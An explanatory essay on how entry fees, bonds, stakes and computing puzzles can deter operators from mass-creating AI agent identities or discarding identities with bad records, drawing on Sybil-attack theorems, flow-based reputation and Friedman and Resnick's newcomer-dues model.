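# Stakes, bonds and entry costs as a defence against mass-created AI agent identities

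## How one operator can hold many agent identities, and what can be charged for each

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out through tools such as a browser or a payment account, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. Agents have also begun to pay each other for services such as a translation, a database query or an hour of computing, without a person having to review the deal. An agent's operator is the person, company or system that controls it and gains from what it does. The other side of the deal usually sees only the agent's identity, which is the name, key or account under which it appears.

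An operator isn't limited to one identity. It can appear as fifty unrelated agents, or cheat a customer and return the next day under a new name. A market can respond by checking who runs each agent, using identity papers, phone numbers or bank accounts. It can also leave operators anonymous and put a price on each identity, so that holding fifty of them, or taking a new one every week, is no longer profitable.

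### Why reputation needs a lasting identity

Buyers usually cannot judge a service before they pay for it, so they look at how the seller treated earlier customers. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat the resulting record as a form of capital. A good record brings orders, and a seller who cheats gives up the income from those orders. They separate the score from the amount of evidence behind it, since a near-perfect rating from three customers attracts less work than the same rating from three thousand. But both belong to the identity, which the operator can abandon, so the threat of a bad record only deters operators who have to keep the same identity.

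People mostly have to keep their identities. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) remarked that changing identity in ordinary life is complex, "often involving national governments and cosmetic surgery", while on the Internet it may take a few keystrokes. The auction site eBay tried to address this by moving a member's old feedback to the new name whenever the member changed names. Friedman and Resnick pointed out that a member could still get a new email address and register again with no trace of the earlier comments.

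The operator of a software agent can copy the agent's files and run the copies side by side, clear an agent's memory so that the program keeps no trace of its past conduct, and write a script to register identities automatically. On open networks, an identity is often just a pair of cryptographic keys: a private key that signs messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. In 2002, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* described a hash of the public key (a short fingerprint computed from it) as a straightforward form of identity. Nobody can forge this identity, and it lasts as long as its holder wants, but the holder can generate another key pair a second later.

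Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, counts it as a merit that an agent can create its own identity at start-up and begin trading at once, without a government or sponsor. Xu also accepts the drawback that nobody can shame an agent into compliance or imprison it. According to *AgentValve* (2026), open agent registries of this kind have been running under the ERC-8004 standard on Ethereum, a public blockchain, since January 2026.

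Wiz's security review *Hacking Moltbook* found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in the same month, advertised 1.5 million registered agents but had only about 17,000 human owners in its database, or 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so a simple loop could add millions more. That average is probably misleading. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had directed his own AI agent to register a million users. If the total includes that million, he accounts for most of the agents, and the other owners had around 30 each.

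An operator can keep a well-reviewed identity and replace the program behind it with a cheaper or more dishonest one. Charging for new identities does not prevent this, because the operator keeps the old one. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address code replacement.

### Many identities at once, or one after another

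A Sybil attack is one operator posing as many independent participants. Douceur introduced the term for computer networks that protect against a bad machine by storing a file on several machines or splitting a task among them. This protection fails if all the machines secretly belong to the same party.

An operator can also use multiple identities to fake reviews in a market for agent services. Suppose it sells data cleaning through an agent called D. It registers three more agents, A, B and C, and has each buy a trivial job from D and leave a glowing review. A buyer who looks up D finds three satisfied customers with no visible connection. The payments barely cost anything because the operator is paying itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the attack with much the same arrangement. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for rating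 agent sellers by their payment records, describes such loops of self-payment as a way to inflate a seller's rank.

An operator with many identities can gain more than reviews. A buyer who asks three agents for competing quotes may get all three from one operator. Where a system allocates something per identity, such as free credits or a share of scarce computing time, an operator with extra identities collects extra shares. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) raises this concern. Holding many identities is not in itself an abuse, since a firm may openly run a hundred agents under its own name. The harm starts when other participants count those agents as independent. A flat price per identity charges a firm that discloses its ownership the same as one that hides it.

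Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. For example, an agent that writes market reports might collect forty prepaid orders at 50 dollars each, deliver nothing and draw forty complaints. The operator keeps the 2,000 dollars, generates a new key, loads the same model with the same instructions, and starts taking orders again with no complaints on record.

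An agent that starts again under a new name loses demand, because its record is clean but not yet good. Gatta and colleagues count rebuilding that demand as part of the cost of a reset, even where the new name is nearly free. Buyers who know that names are cheap can add to this cost by treating every newcomer badly until it has a record. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) uses the common phrase "pay their dues" for what newcomers must do, and calls this an inherent social cost because honest newcomers suffer it too.

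An operator can combine mass registration with the replacement of identities after misconduct. The two abuses are easy to tell apart in theory, and Gatta and colleagues model only the second. An operator can register thirty agents on one day, let them age and review each other for a few months, and then use them for misconduct one at a time, discarding each afterwards. Each replacement already has a history, so the operator avoids much of the work of rebuilding a reputation.

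### Four kinds of charge

An entry fee is a non-refundable payment for a new identity. A bond is a deposit that the operator gets back after good conduct and forfeits after misconduct. A stake is a bond locked in a network's own software, usually a blockchain contract (a program on a shared ledger that can hold and pay out money). Slashing is the confiscation of all or part of a stake after a fault. Bonds and stakes have a lock-up period, during which the operator can neither withdraw the money nor use it for anything else. A computing puzzle, also called proof of work, is a calculation that takes a lot of computing power to solve but little to check.

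| Charge | Who receives the money | Does it come back? | What triggers the loss | Abuse it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | The marketplace or registry | No | Registration itself | Both, since every new identity costs the fee again |
| Bond | A custodian holds it; after misconduct it goes to the marketplace or the injured customer | Yes, after the lock-up period | A finding of misconduct | Mainly whitewashing |
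| Stake with slashing | A contract holds it; after a fault the contract destroys it or pays it out | Yes, after the lock-up period | A fault under the network's rules | Whitewashing, and Sybil attacks where votes or work go by stake |
| Computing puzzle | No one in the market; it goes on electricity and hardware | No | Registration itself | Mainly Sybil attacks by mass registration |

Operators spend money on fees and puzzles whether they are honest or not, and at a point when nobody can tell. Friedman and Resnick call a monetary fee a pure transfer, since one party's loss is another's gain. They call a deliberately slow registration procedure wasteful, and a puzzle is wasteful in the same sense because it uses up electricity.

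Because a fee is a transfer, some operators can also get part or all of it back. A marketplace that runs its own agents pays their fees to itself. If a network shares its fees equally among all identities, an operator who holds a tenth of the identities gets back a tenth of every fee it pays.

Bonds and stakes are deposits that an operator gets back if it behaves honestly and loses if it doesn't, so in principle only dishonest operators pay. This works only if someone notices the misconduct and attributes it to the right identity before the lock-up period ends, because once the operator withdraws the deposit there is nothing left to confiscate. If whoever reports a fault gets a share of the confiscated stake, an operator about to lose its stake can also report itself through a second identity and recover that share. Even a well-run bond makes misconduct more expensive but does not prevent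 it. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, counts economic bonds among the weaker trust models, perhaps acceptable for lower-risk assistive agents, and calls for strong cryptographic guarantees for high-stakes autonomous ones.

Some networks give votes in proportion to stake, so an operator who splits one stake across a hundred identities gets no extra votes. Gatta and colleagues set the stake in proportion to the value of the business that the agent handles, so an operator who spreads the same business over a hundred agents stakes the same total as before. Their rule protects customers against an agent that steals their money, but it adds no charge for an extra identity.

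In Douceur's version of the puzzle, the checker sends the applicant a large random number $y$. The applicant must find, within a time limit, two values $x$ and $z$ such that a hash of all three strung together ends in $n$ zero bits. With a good hash function there is no shortcut, so the applicant tries candidates until one works. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected number of tries, but the checker can still verify the answer with a single calculation.

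### What N identities cost

With an entry fee $F$, the cost of $N$ identities is

$$C_{\text{fee}} = N F.$$

A thousand identities at 10 dollars each cost 10,000 dollars. If each identity instead requires solving a computational puzzle that takes $h$ tries on average, and each try costs the operator $c$, the expected cost of $N$ identities is $N h c$. Unlike a fixed fee, $c$ varies between operators, because some have faster chips or cheaper power.

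For a bond of size $B$, let $r$ be the yearly return that the operator gives up on the locked money, $T$ the lock-up period in years, and $K$ the number of bonds it forfeits. Then

$$C_{\text{bond}} = N B r T + K B.$$

If an operator posts a thousand bonds of 10 dollars for three months and could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year on the money, it needs 10,000 dollars up front but loses only 125 dollars in forgone returns, provided it forfeits no bonds. For an unforfeited bond to cost as much as the 10-dollar fee, the bond would have to be $F/(rT)$, or 800 dollars. A bond is therefore a weak charge on the number of identities an operator holds, but a much stronger one on identities caught cheating.

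In the formula, the cost of locking up money is proportional to the amount. Gatta and colleagues use this as their simple case, but more generally let the cost rise faster than the amount. They also mention that a network could pay a return on stakes to make honest operation less expensive. If it paid 4 per cent in the example, $r$ would drop to 1 per cent and the 125 dollars to 25, for honest and Sybil operators alike.

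The lock-up period also matters when an operator uses identities one after another, because a returned 10-dollar bond can back the next identity. With a three-month lock-up, the operator can run four identities a year for 50 cents of forgone return, compared with 40 dollars if each identity required a 10-dollar fee. This works only if the operator withdraws each bond before anyone proves misconduct. If it fails every time, it loses 40 dollars in bonds over the year. Even that loss is small compared with the 2,000 dollars that the seller of market reports made from one abandoned name.

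A charge therefore deters an operator from adding an identity only if it exceeds what that identity would earn, and those earnings vary. A fourth fake reviewer may help a seller a good deal and a four-hundredth hardly at all, so a modest fee can limit the size of a Sybil attack without preventing it. But where each identity collects its own share of free credits, the four-hundredth is worth as much as the first, and a fee below the value of a share sets no limit. Honest newcomers also have to weigh the fee against what they expect to earn. Xu gives a tenth of a cent as a plausible price for a single call to a model, and at that price a 10-dollar fee takes all the revenue from the first 10,000 calls. A wealthy developer, or an operator whose thousands of cheap agents each bring in a little, faces the same posted fee but weighs it against quite different sums.

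## What the proofs say about identities that cost nothing

Two theorems from the early 2000s are used to justify charging for identities. Neither covers every kind of reputation, so they don't prove the usual claim that no reputation system can withstand Sybil attacks while identities are free. Douceur proved that strangers on a network can show they are separate parties only by committing resources. Cheng and Friedman proved that extra identities can defeat a large class of reputation scores, but their result doesn't apply to some scores that a buyer computes from its own trust links.

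### Telling strangers apart by their resources

Douceur modelled a network without a central authority, where participants know each other only through messages. Conditions in the model are unusually favourable, because every message arrives within a fixed time and nobody can flood the system to shut others out. If strangers can't prove that they are separate parties even under these conditions, they have little chance of doing so on a real network.

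A participant who wants to know whether two identities belong to two parties can ask a trusted agency, test the identities itself, or rely on what others report. Without the agency, even those reports depend on tests. The only convincing test is a task that two parties can do but one cannot, so it has to require a scarce resource, such as computing speed, storage or bandwidth. The task also has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to complete.

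Suppose that the weakest honest participant has resources $r_M$ and an operator has $\rho$ times as much. Since $g$ of the weakest participants could pass the test under $g$ identities, resources of $g\,r_M$ are enough for $g$ identities. The operator can therefore present

$$g = \lfloor \rho \rfloor$$

of them, that is, $\rho$ rounded down. If a cheap laptop can just solve a puzzle within the time limit, an operator with 5,000 times the laptop's speed can pass as 5,000 agents. If the checker doubles the difficulty, the operator still passes as 2,500 agents and the laptop's owner can't register at all.

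Douceur's argument also applies to fees, which he did not discuss. The poorest newcomer that the market wants to admit must be able to afford the fee, so an operator with 5,000 times that newcomer's budget can buy 5,000 identities.

The limit of $\rho$ identities holds only if the checker tests all identities at the same time. Otherwise the operator can solve one puzzle, register, and use the same machine for the next, so even a slow machine can eventually produce any number of identities. In a market that admits new agents every day, simultaneous testing would require retesting every existing agent whenever a new one arrives. Storage tests partly avoid this problem, because the checker can give each identity a large file of random data and keep asking for excerpts, so that the disk space stays occupied. Douceur objected that such a test also takes up most of every honest participant's disk.

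An operator can't reuse a fee, so registering a thousand identities one after another costs as much as registering them all at once. The operator can reuse the money from a bond after the lock-up period, just as it can reuse storage after the storage test. After solving a puzzle, it can reuse the machine but not the electricity, so it still pays for each identity even when it can create any number of them.

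Testing every identity takes a lot of work, so a participant might also accept any identity that $q$ already accepted identities vouch for. An operator that can pass the test $q$ times can then use those $q$ identities to vouch for as many others as it likes, without taking the test again. If $q = 3$, for example, an operator with three laptops that each pass the test can get a million agents accepted.

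Even an operator with a single laptop can gain extra identities if honest participants test newcomers at different times. Suppose a hundred participants run tests, and an identity is accepted once five of them vouch for it. The operator can take the first five tests as one agent, the next five as another, and so on, until it has 20 accepted identities. A network that could tolerate dishonesty in a third of its identities could then tolerate only one dishonest operator in sixty.

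Douceur's puzzle has two unknowns, $x$ and $z$, so that an honest newcomer can answer five checkers at once with one solution. The newcomer strings the checkers' random numbers together, solves a single puzzle, and gives each checker the parts before and after its own number as $x$ and $z$. A checker can still catch an operator who uses one solution for two identities, because both will submit pieces of the same string.

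For the tests to work, participants would need nearly equal resources, the whole system would have to coordinate its tests, and the number of parties required to vouch for an identity would have to exceed the number that are dishonest or faulty. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic for large networks. He also pointed out that some systems implicitly rely on an authority. For example, a network that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on whoever hands out the addresses.

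These proofs all concern counting separate parties. They rule out a free defence for anything that depends on the count, such as one vote per agent or three independent quotes. But a reputation score need not depend on the count, so there might be a formula under which an operator gains nothing from extra identities.

### Copying the trust graph

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function has this property. They represented trust as a graph, with a node for each identity and an arrow from each node to every node it trusts. Each arrow's weight is the amount of trust, which might come from past purchases. A reputation function takes the graph and gives every node a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the arrows and their weights, not on the nodes' names. Average ratings, counts of good reviews and PageRank,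 the formula Google first used to rank web pages, are all symmetric.

*Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) defines a Sybil strategy as one in which the attacker replaces its node with several, divides the trust it receives among them without changing the total, and draws any arrows it likes between them. It calls a function rank-sybilproof if no attacker can use such a strategy to catch up with a participant who was ahead of it. The theorem is that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, apart from useless ones that give everybody the same score.

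In the proof, the attacker copies the entire market. Take any graph in which the attacker M scores lower than some participant Q. M registers a new identity for every node and draws the same arrows among the new identities as among the originals. The graph now has two identical halves with no arrows between them. Swapping every node with its copy leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric function must give Q and its copy Q′ the same score. M owns Q′, so it now has an identity that scores as high as Q, without persuading any honest participant to trust it. The proof relies only on the formula's symmetry, so a more sophisticated formula doesn't help if it is still symmetric.

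Take four agents. P, R and M each trust Q, and Q trusts P. The score is a simple version of PageRank in which every node starts with half a point and passes on half its score, divided equally among the nodes it trusts. Nobody trusts R or M, so they stay at $\tfrac12$. For the other two,

$$q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(p + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\right), \qquad p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 q,$$

which gives $q = \tfrac53$ and $p = \tfrac43$.

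| Identity | Owner | Score before the attack | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Honest | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| P | Honest | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| R | Honest | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| M | Attacker | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Q′ | Attacker | none | 5/3 |
| P′ | Attacker | none | 4/3 |
| R′ and M′ | Attacker | none | 1/2 each |

M started in last place and is now tied for first. A buyer who picks at random among the top-scoring agents gets one of M's agents half the time. If M makes nine copies of the market, that rises to nine times in ten.

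Copying simplifies the proof, but an attacker who knows the formula needs fewer identities. Suppose M stops trusting Q and exchanges trust with $k$ new identities of its own. M's score rises to $(k+2)/3$, while Q's falls to $\tfrac43$ because M no longer contributes to it. M draws level with Q with two new identities and passes it with three.

Loiseau also states a stronger theorem, that every symmetric formula has some market, though not every market, in which adding just one identity is enough for an attacker to catch up. This follows from the copying attack. In the copied graph, Q′ is level with Q. If we merge Q′ with M's other identities one at a time, we end with only M's original node, which is below Q, so at some step the merged node must have dropped below Q. In the graph just after that step, an attacker with one node is behind Q and can catch up by splitting that node in two.

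### What a price does to the attack

With an entry fee $F$ of 10 dollars, copying the four agents above costs 40 dollars. According to *AgentValve*, operators had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. Copying a market with 550,000 identities would cost 5.5 million dollars at the same fee.

But the attacker will look for something cheaper than a full copy. In the example, it can buy a tie for 20 dollars and sole first place for 30. If the cheapest attack needs $k$ extra identities and a higher rank is worth $V$ to the attacker, a fee of $F$ per identity deters the attack only when $kF > V$. By the one-identity theorem, $k$ may be as low as 1, so a market can't set a small fee and count on the attacker having to pay it thousands of times.

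A refundable bond deters this attack much less. At the rate of return and lock-up period used earlier, an attacker who posted the 5.5 million dollars as bonds would lose only about 69,000 dollars in returns. The copies only vouch for each other and may never cheat a customer, so a rule that confiscates bonds for bad service might never apply to them. To confiscate their bonds, the market would have to detect the fake trust links and treat them as misconduct.

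### Scores computed from one participant's own links

The copying attack fails if the buyer P computes scores from its own position in the graph. P has an arrow to Q but none to Q′. The fake half contains a P′ that trusts Q′, but no chain of arrows leads from P to P′, so P can ignore everything in that half. This score is not symmetric because it treats the buyer's own node differently from the copy. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which non-symmetric scores built on paths and flows resist Sybils. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls full personalisation a necessary condition for a Sybil-proof system.

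One personal score is the maximum flow, which is the total that could flow from the buyer to the seller through all the arrows together if each arrow were a pipe with a capacity equal to its weight. Any flow from the buyer to an attacker's identity has to pass through an arrow from an honest participant to one of the attacker's identities. If there are only two such arrows, each with a capacity of 10, none of the attacker's identities can receive more than 20. The limit stays at 20 even if the attacker adds a thousand identities and connects them with arrows of capacity 1,000.

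Maximum flow prevents an agent from raising its score by creating identities, but not from raising its rank. Suppose buyer S trusts agent I with 2 units and agent J with 1, while I trusts J with 2. The flow to I is 2 and the flow to J is 3, because J receives 2 through I. Agent I then splits into two identities. One receives the trust from S, and the other keeps the link to J but receives nothing. J's flow drops to 1, and I moves ahead with its original 2. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as proof against gains in both value and rank. Loiseau lists it as proof against gains in value only, and the example supports his classification.

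A buyer who needs a ranking can use PathRank, which scores agents by the shortest trust path from the buyer. Loiseau lists it as preventing both gains. Extra identities can't shorten the attacker's path, and the shortest path to anyone closer to the buyer doesn't run through the attacker.

Stannat and colleagues found a more serious gap when they added up the scores of all an operator's identities. They studied networks whose members do work for each other, such as file-sharing networks. Suppose an agent has earned a flow of 10 from a buyer through real work. It registers 100 more identities and reports that each did 10 units of work for it. Each of them now also has a flow of 10, because the calculation for each identity ignores the capacity used by the others. If the network serves every identity according to its own score, the operator can collect on the same work 101 times.

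To prevent this, they require that parallel identities behind one agent together get no more than a single identity would get in the same position. The rule also applies to honest agents, so ten newcomers who have each worked only for the same established agent have to share one newcomer's score. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse) discusses a similar trade-off between how useful a reputation is and how well it tolerates Sybils.

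Limits per identity cause trouble in other designs too. The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) limits the damage each malicious user can do, so an operator who appears as a thousand users can do up to a thousand times as much, unless something else limits the number of users.

### A shared limit on payments

The payment protocol in *AgentValve* avoids the problem by making all identities behind a link draw on the same capacity, so a hundred fake sellers behind a link with a capacity of 10 have to share that 10. When a buyer pays a seller, a blockchain contract checks that trust paths with enough free capacity connect the two, then transfers the money. It also reserves the amount on every link along those paths, so that no other payment can use it. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from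 buyer to seller with capacity equal to the price. If the buyer complains, the contract permanently removes the reserved capacity.

Let $H$ be the honest agents, $A$ all the agents under the attacker's control, and $C_t(H,A)$ the total capacity of the links from $H$ to $A$ at time $t$. The most that honest agents stand to lose at that time, counting open payments and any further ones they could make, satisfies

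$$F_H(t) \le C_t(H,A).$$

The limit doesn't depend on the number of agents in $A$. Fake sales between the attacker's own agents don't raise it, because they create links only inside $A$.

The developers built a graph from Ethereum transactions and attached between 1 and 10,000 fake agents to selected regions of it. They compared the flow rule with two rules that set payment limits by the number or the total value of good reviews. The possible loss grew in proportion to the number of fake agents under both of these rules, but stayed constant under the flow rule. The proof already guarantees this, so the test mainly checks the software.

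The limit applies to the amount at risk at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the contract frees the capacity and the operator can cheat again. An operator can also earn real links through honest sales and cheat later.

Malicious buyers can also destroy capacity between honest agents by making false complaints. To limit this, the system requires an attacker to first pay honest sellers for links into the honest part of the graph. With paths of at most 16 links, the attacker can destroy up to 15 dollars of capacity for each dollar paid. The attacker may also get that dollar refunded and keep the link.

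### What this costs honest newcomers

A flow score gives a new fake agent zero because no honest participant has linked to it, and an honest newcomer gets zero for the same reason. *AgentValve* addresses this with TrustRoots, participants that it assumes are honest and whose links start the network. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee, and a TrustRoot gives it a link with a capacity equal to the fee. A new seller who wants to take $50 worth of orders at once must therefore pay $50 first. An attacker who pays $50 and then steals $50 only breaks even, provided the victim complains in time.

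The protocol can limit the damage from fake agents without a fee, but it still charges an entry fee for the first link. The fee is charged per dollar of trust, so fifty identities with a one-dollar link each cost the same in total as one identity with a 50-dollar link. An honest seller can start with a one-dollar link and grow through satisfied customers, but it never gets the fee back. A new buyer pays no entry fee and can make its first purchase through a TrustRoot's link to the seller. The TrustRoots are a small version of the trusted agency that Douceur's model left out.

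Participants who already have links can also have trouble making payments. The developers tried 100 payments on the Ethereum graph, which had 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. No payment was larger than the median link capacity of about 12 dollars. Although a chain of links connected every pair, 44 of the payments were impossible by any route, and the most generous routing settings allowed only 50. On simulated graphs with six links per participant, almost all payments succeeded once the software could split each one between two paths and use up to ten links per path. A denser market might solve the problem, but the simulation assumes this density and does not show how agents would reach it.

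Each payment also costs 4 to 21 cents in blockchain fees, even over a single direct link. Xu considered a tenth of a cent a plausible price for one call to a model, so the fees would be 40 to 210 times the price of the call. The protocol therefore suits larger purchases better than single calls.

### Which kinds of reputation need a price

Without an authority that checks who is behind each identity, the need for a price depends on how a market uses its scores.

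| Use of reputation | Can free identities defeat it? | What a price has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Counting separate parties, as in votes or independent quotes | Yes | Cost more than an extra identity earns |
| One public score from a symmetric formula, such as an average rating or PageRank | Yes | Make the cheapest attack cost more than the higher rank is worth |
| A personal flow score that entitles each identity to service separately | Yes, through parallel identities | Cost more than the service each identity collects, unless the identities share one limit |
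| A personal flow limit that all identities behind a link share | No | Pay for a newcomer's first link, if nobody gives it one |
| A personal ranking by shortest trust path | No | Pay for a newcomer's first link, if nobody gives it one |

A public score can also work without a price on identities if it gives extra weight to a few trusted participants, because it is then no longer symmetric. The market has to choose those participants well, and everyone else has to accept the choice.

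Cheng and Friedman's theorem concerns a fixed graph, so it does not cover whitewashing, in which an operator abandons an identity with a bad record and starts a new one. Under a flow limit, the operator gains little from this if the new identity starts with no links. But many markets will have reason to give unknown sellers some trust so that honest newcomers can get started. An operator who uses only one identity at a time can then collect that trust again under each new name, so even a market with personal scores needs an entry fee or dues to make whitewashing unprofitable.

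## Distrust of newcomers and entry fees in Friedman and Resnick's model

Friedman and Resnick found that most cooperation can survive whitewashing when new names are free, provided that everyone treats newcomers badly. Gatta and colleagues count this line of work among the closest to their own model of AI agent markets.

### The game

The model has $M$ players at any time, who meet in random pairs once per period. In each meeting, both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If two agents trade data for money, cooperating could mean sending good data or paying in full, and defecting could mean sending junk or not paying. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

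| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the partner does, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 2, so each defection reduces their combined payoff by 1. The average payoff per meeting is 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects.

After each period a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leave, for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players arrive. A player stays for $1/\alpha$ periods on average, or ten periods if $\alpha = 0.1$. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is using it. Before each period a player can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

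Each player uses one name at a time, so the model covers whitewashing but not Sybil attacks. The public record is also complete and accurate, which rules out fake reviews. Friedman and Resnick knew this assumption was optimistic, and they mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because users feared getting it in return.

### Why punishment fails when names are free

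If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to deter cheating: players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous period. A player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next meeting, if they are still in the market. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the expected loss is 1.8, which is more than the gain. Even if each player accidentally does the opposite of what they intended with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the average payoff is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

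This rule fails when names are free, because a cheat can take a new name and the next partner will cooperate again. A player who cheats and changes names every period earns 2 per meeting, or 20 over ten meetings, while an honest player earns 10.

The players could instead punish everyone, by all cooperating until anybody defects and then all defecting forever. A new name no longer helps a cheat, who earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. If nobody makes mistakes, this threat keeps everyone cooperating as long as $\alpha$ is at most one half.

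However, a single mistake ends cooperation for good, so the long-run average payoff is zero. Someone may press the wrong key, or lose the connection in the middle of a game and look like a bad loser. In a market of 1,000 players, each with a one in 1,000 chance of an error per period, the chance of getting through ten periods without an error is about 1 in 22,000. Shortening the collective punishment doesn't help in a large market, because a new error occurs in almost every period.

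A few malicious players would do the same damage as errors. Friedman and Resnick thought that if one act could bring down a social order, somebody would do it for fun.

### Newcomers pay dues

Players can also reward good records instead of punishing bad ones. Friedman and Resnick call one such strategy "paying your dues". Veterans cooperate with veterans, and newcomers with newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability $\hat q$. A public random draw in each period decides whether veterans may defect against newcomers, so everyone can tell permitted defection from cheating. Everyone defects against players who break the rules, so those players take a new name and start again as newcomers.

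The dues have to be just high enough to make cheating unprofitable. In a large market without errors, a veteran who cheats gains 1. With probability $1-\alpha$ they are still there in the next period, now as a newcomer. They then meet a veteran with probability $1-\alpha$ and lose 2 if that veteran defects. They also give up the chance to exploit a newcomer themselves, which would have been worth 1 and would have come up with probability $\alpha$. Cheating doesn't pay if

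$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat q\,\bigl[\,2(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\bigr] \ge 1,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\hat q = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

is the smallest probability that works. For $\alpha = 0.1$ it is $1/(0.9 \times 1.9)$, or about 0.585. Veterans then exploit newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings with them.

At that rate a newcomer loses 1.05 units on average in the first meeting, slightly more than honest trade would have brought. They later recover about half of this by exploiting newcomers in turn, leaving a net loss of 0.53 units out of a possible lifetime total of 10.

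To get the average payoff for the whole market, note that a player defects only if they are a veteran, meet a newcomer and the draw allows it. The probability of all three is $(1-\alpha)\,\alpha\,\hat q = \alpha/(2-\alpha)$. Each defection destroys one unit, so

$$V = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

which is about 0.947 for $\alpha = 0.1$. The same formulas give these values for other rates of turnover:

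| Turnover $\alpha$ | Average number of meetings | Veteran–newcomer meetings with exploitation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 51% | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58% | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 69% | 0.889 |

Dues therefore cause little loss in a market where participants stay long, and more where they come and go. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.38, which means fewer than 2.6 meetings on average, $\hat q$ would have to exceed 1, so even exploiting every newcomer would not deter cheats. Operators who create an agent for a single job and then delete it would be in this range, unless they reuse its name for the next agent.

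Friedman and Resnick found several kinds of dues in real markets. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship to a veteran immediately, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people traded *Magic* playing cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

Distrust can also drive newcomers away, an effect the model leaves out because it has a fixed number of arrivals. Friedman and Resnick cite a newspaper report about an online support group for parents of premature babies. After a girl had deceived the group for months, members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

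### Why no other rule does much better

Most newcomers have done nothing wrong, so it seems wasteful to exploit them all. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Let $V^*(\varepsilon, M)$ be the highest average payoff that any equilibrium can reach with error rate $\varepsilon$ and $M$ players. They define the stable value as

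$$SV = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\ \lim_{M \to \infty} V^*(\varepsilon, M)$$

and show that it equals $1 - \alpha/(2-\alpha)$ when names are free and $\alpha$ is below 0.3. With permanent names it is 1.

The theorem takes the limit in population size before the limit in error rate, so there is always an error somewhere in the market, however rare errors are. It doesn't rule out collective punishment in a small group that almost never makes mistakes.

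The proof starts from the fact that veterans must expect to do better than newcomers, by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating once, or someone would cheat and return under a new name. The most efficient way to create this difference is for veterans to defect against newcomers, because each defection takes two units from a newcomer and gives one to a veteran. If newcomers defect against each other, veterans gain nothing. Starting newcomers on low-value trades is also less efficient, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

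Imposing dues only after somebody has cheated would be better still. For example, veterans could waive dues after any period without a defection, but with 1,000 players and an error rate of 1 per cent, only about one period in 23,000 would qualify. The players could also raise dues gradually with the number of defections. In a large market, however, accidental defections vary so much from period to period that one more deliberate defection hardly changes how newcomers are treated in the next period, and the effect is too small to deter a cheat.

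The theorem assumes players who calculate perfectly, so it doesn't settle what people do when experimenters let them change identity in the laboratory.

### An entry fee in place of dues

An entry fee replaces the dues with an explicit charge. If each new name costs $F$, veterans can cooperate with newcomers, because a cheat who comes back has to pay again. The cheat gains 1 and pays $F$ with probability $1-\alpha$, so a fee of $1/(1-\alpha)$ is enough to deter cheating. For $\alpha = 0.1$ that is about 1.11 units, the same as a returning cheat would lose under dues. Unlike dues, a fee doesn't require anyone to defect, so the average payoff returns to 1, apart from errors.

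If the market keeps the entry fee, players end up with 8.89 units each over a lifetime, compared with 9.47 under dues. The total with the fee is higher, at 10 units per player, only because it includes the 1.11 units that the market keeps.

Friedman and Resnick considered returning the entry fees by dividing each period's fees equally among everyone who took part in the period before. If a tenth of the players are new, each participant receives a tenth of a fee per period, so someone who stays for ten periods gets the whole fee back. But the payments give players a reason to stay after they have lost interest. This incentive would probably be stronger for operators of AI agents, since leaving an idle program registered costs almost nothing. The scheme may also deter short-term players, since someone who plans to leave after two periods would get back only a fifth of the fee.

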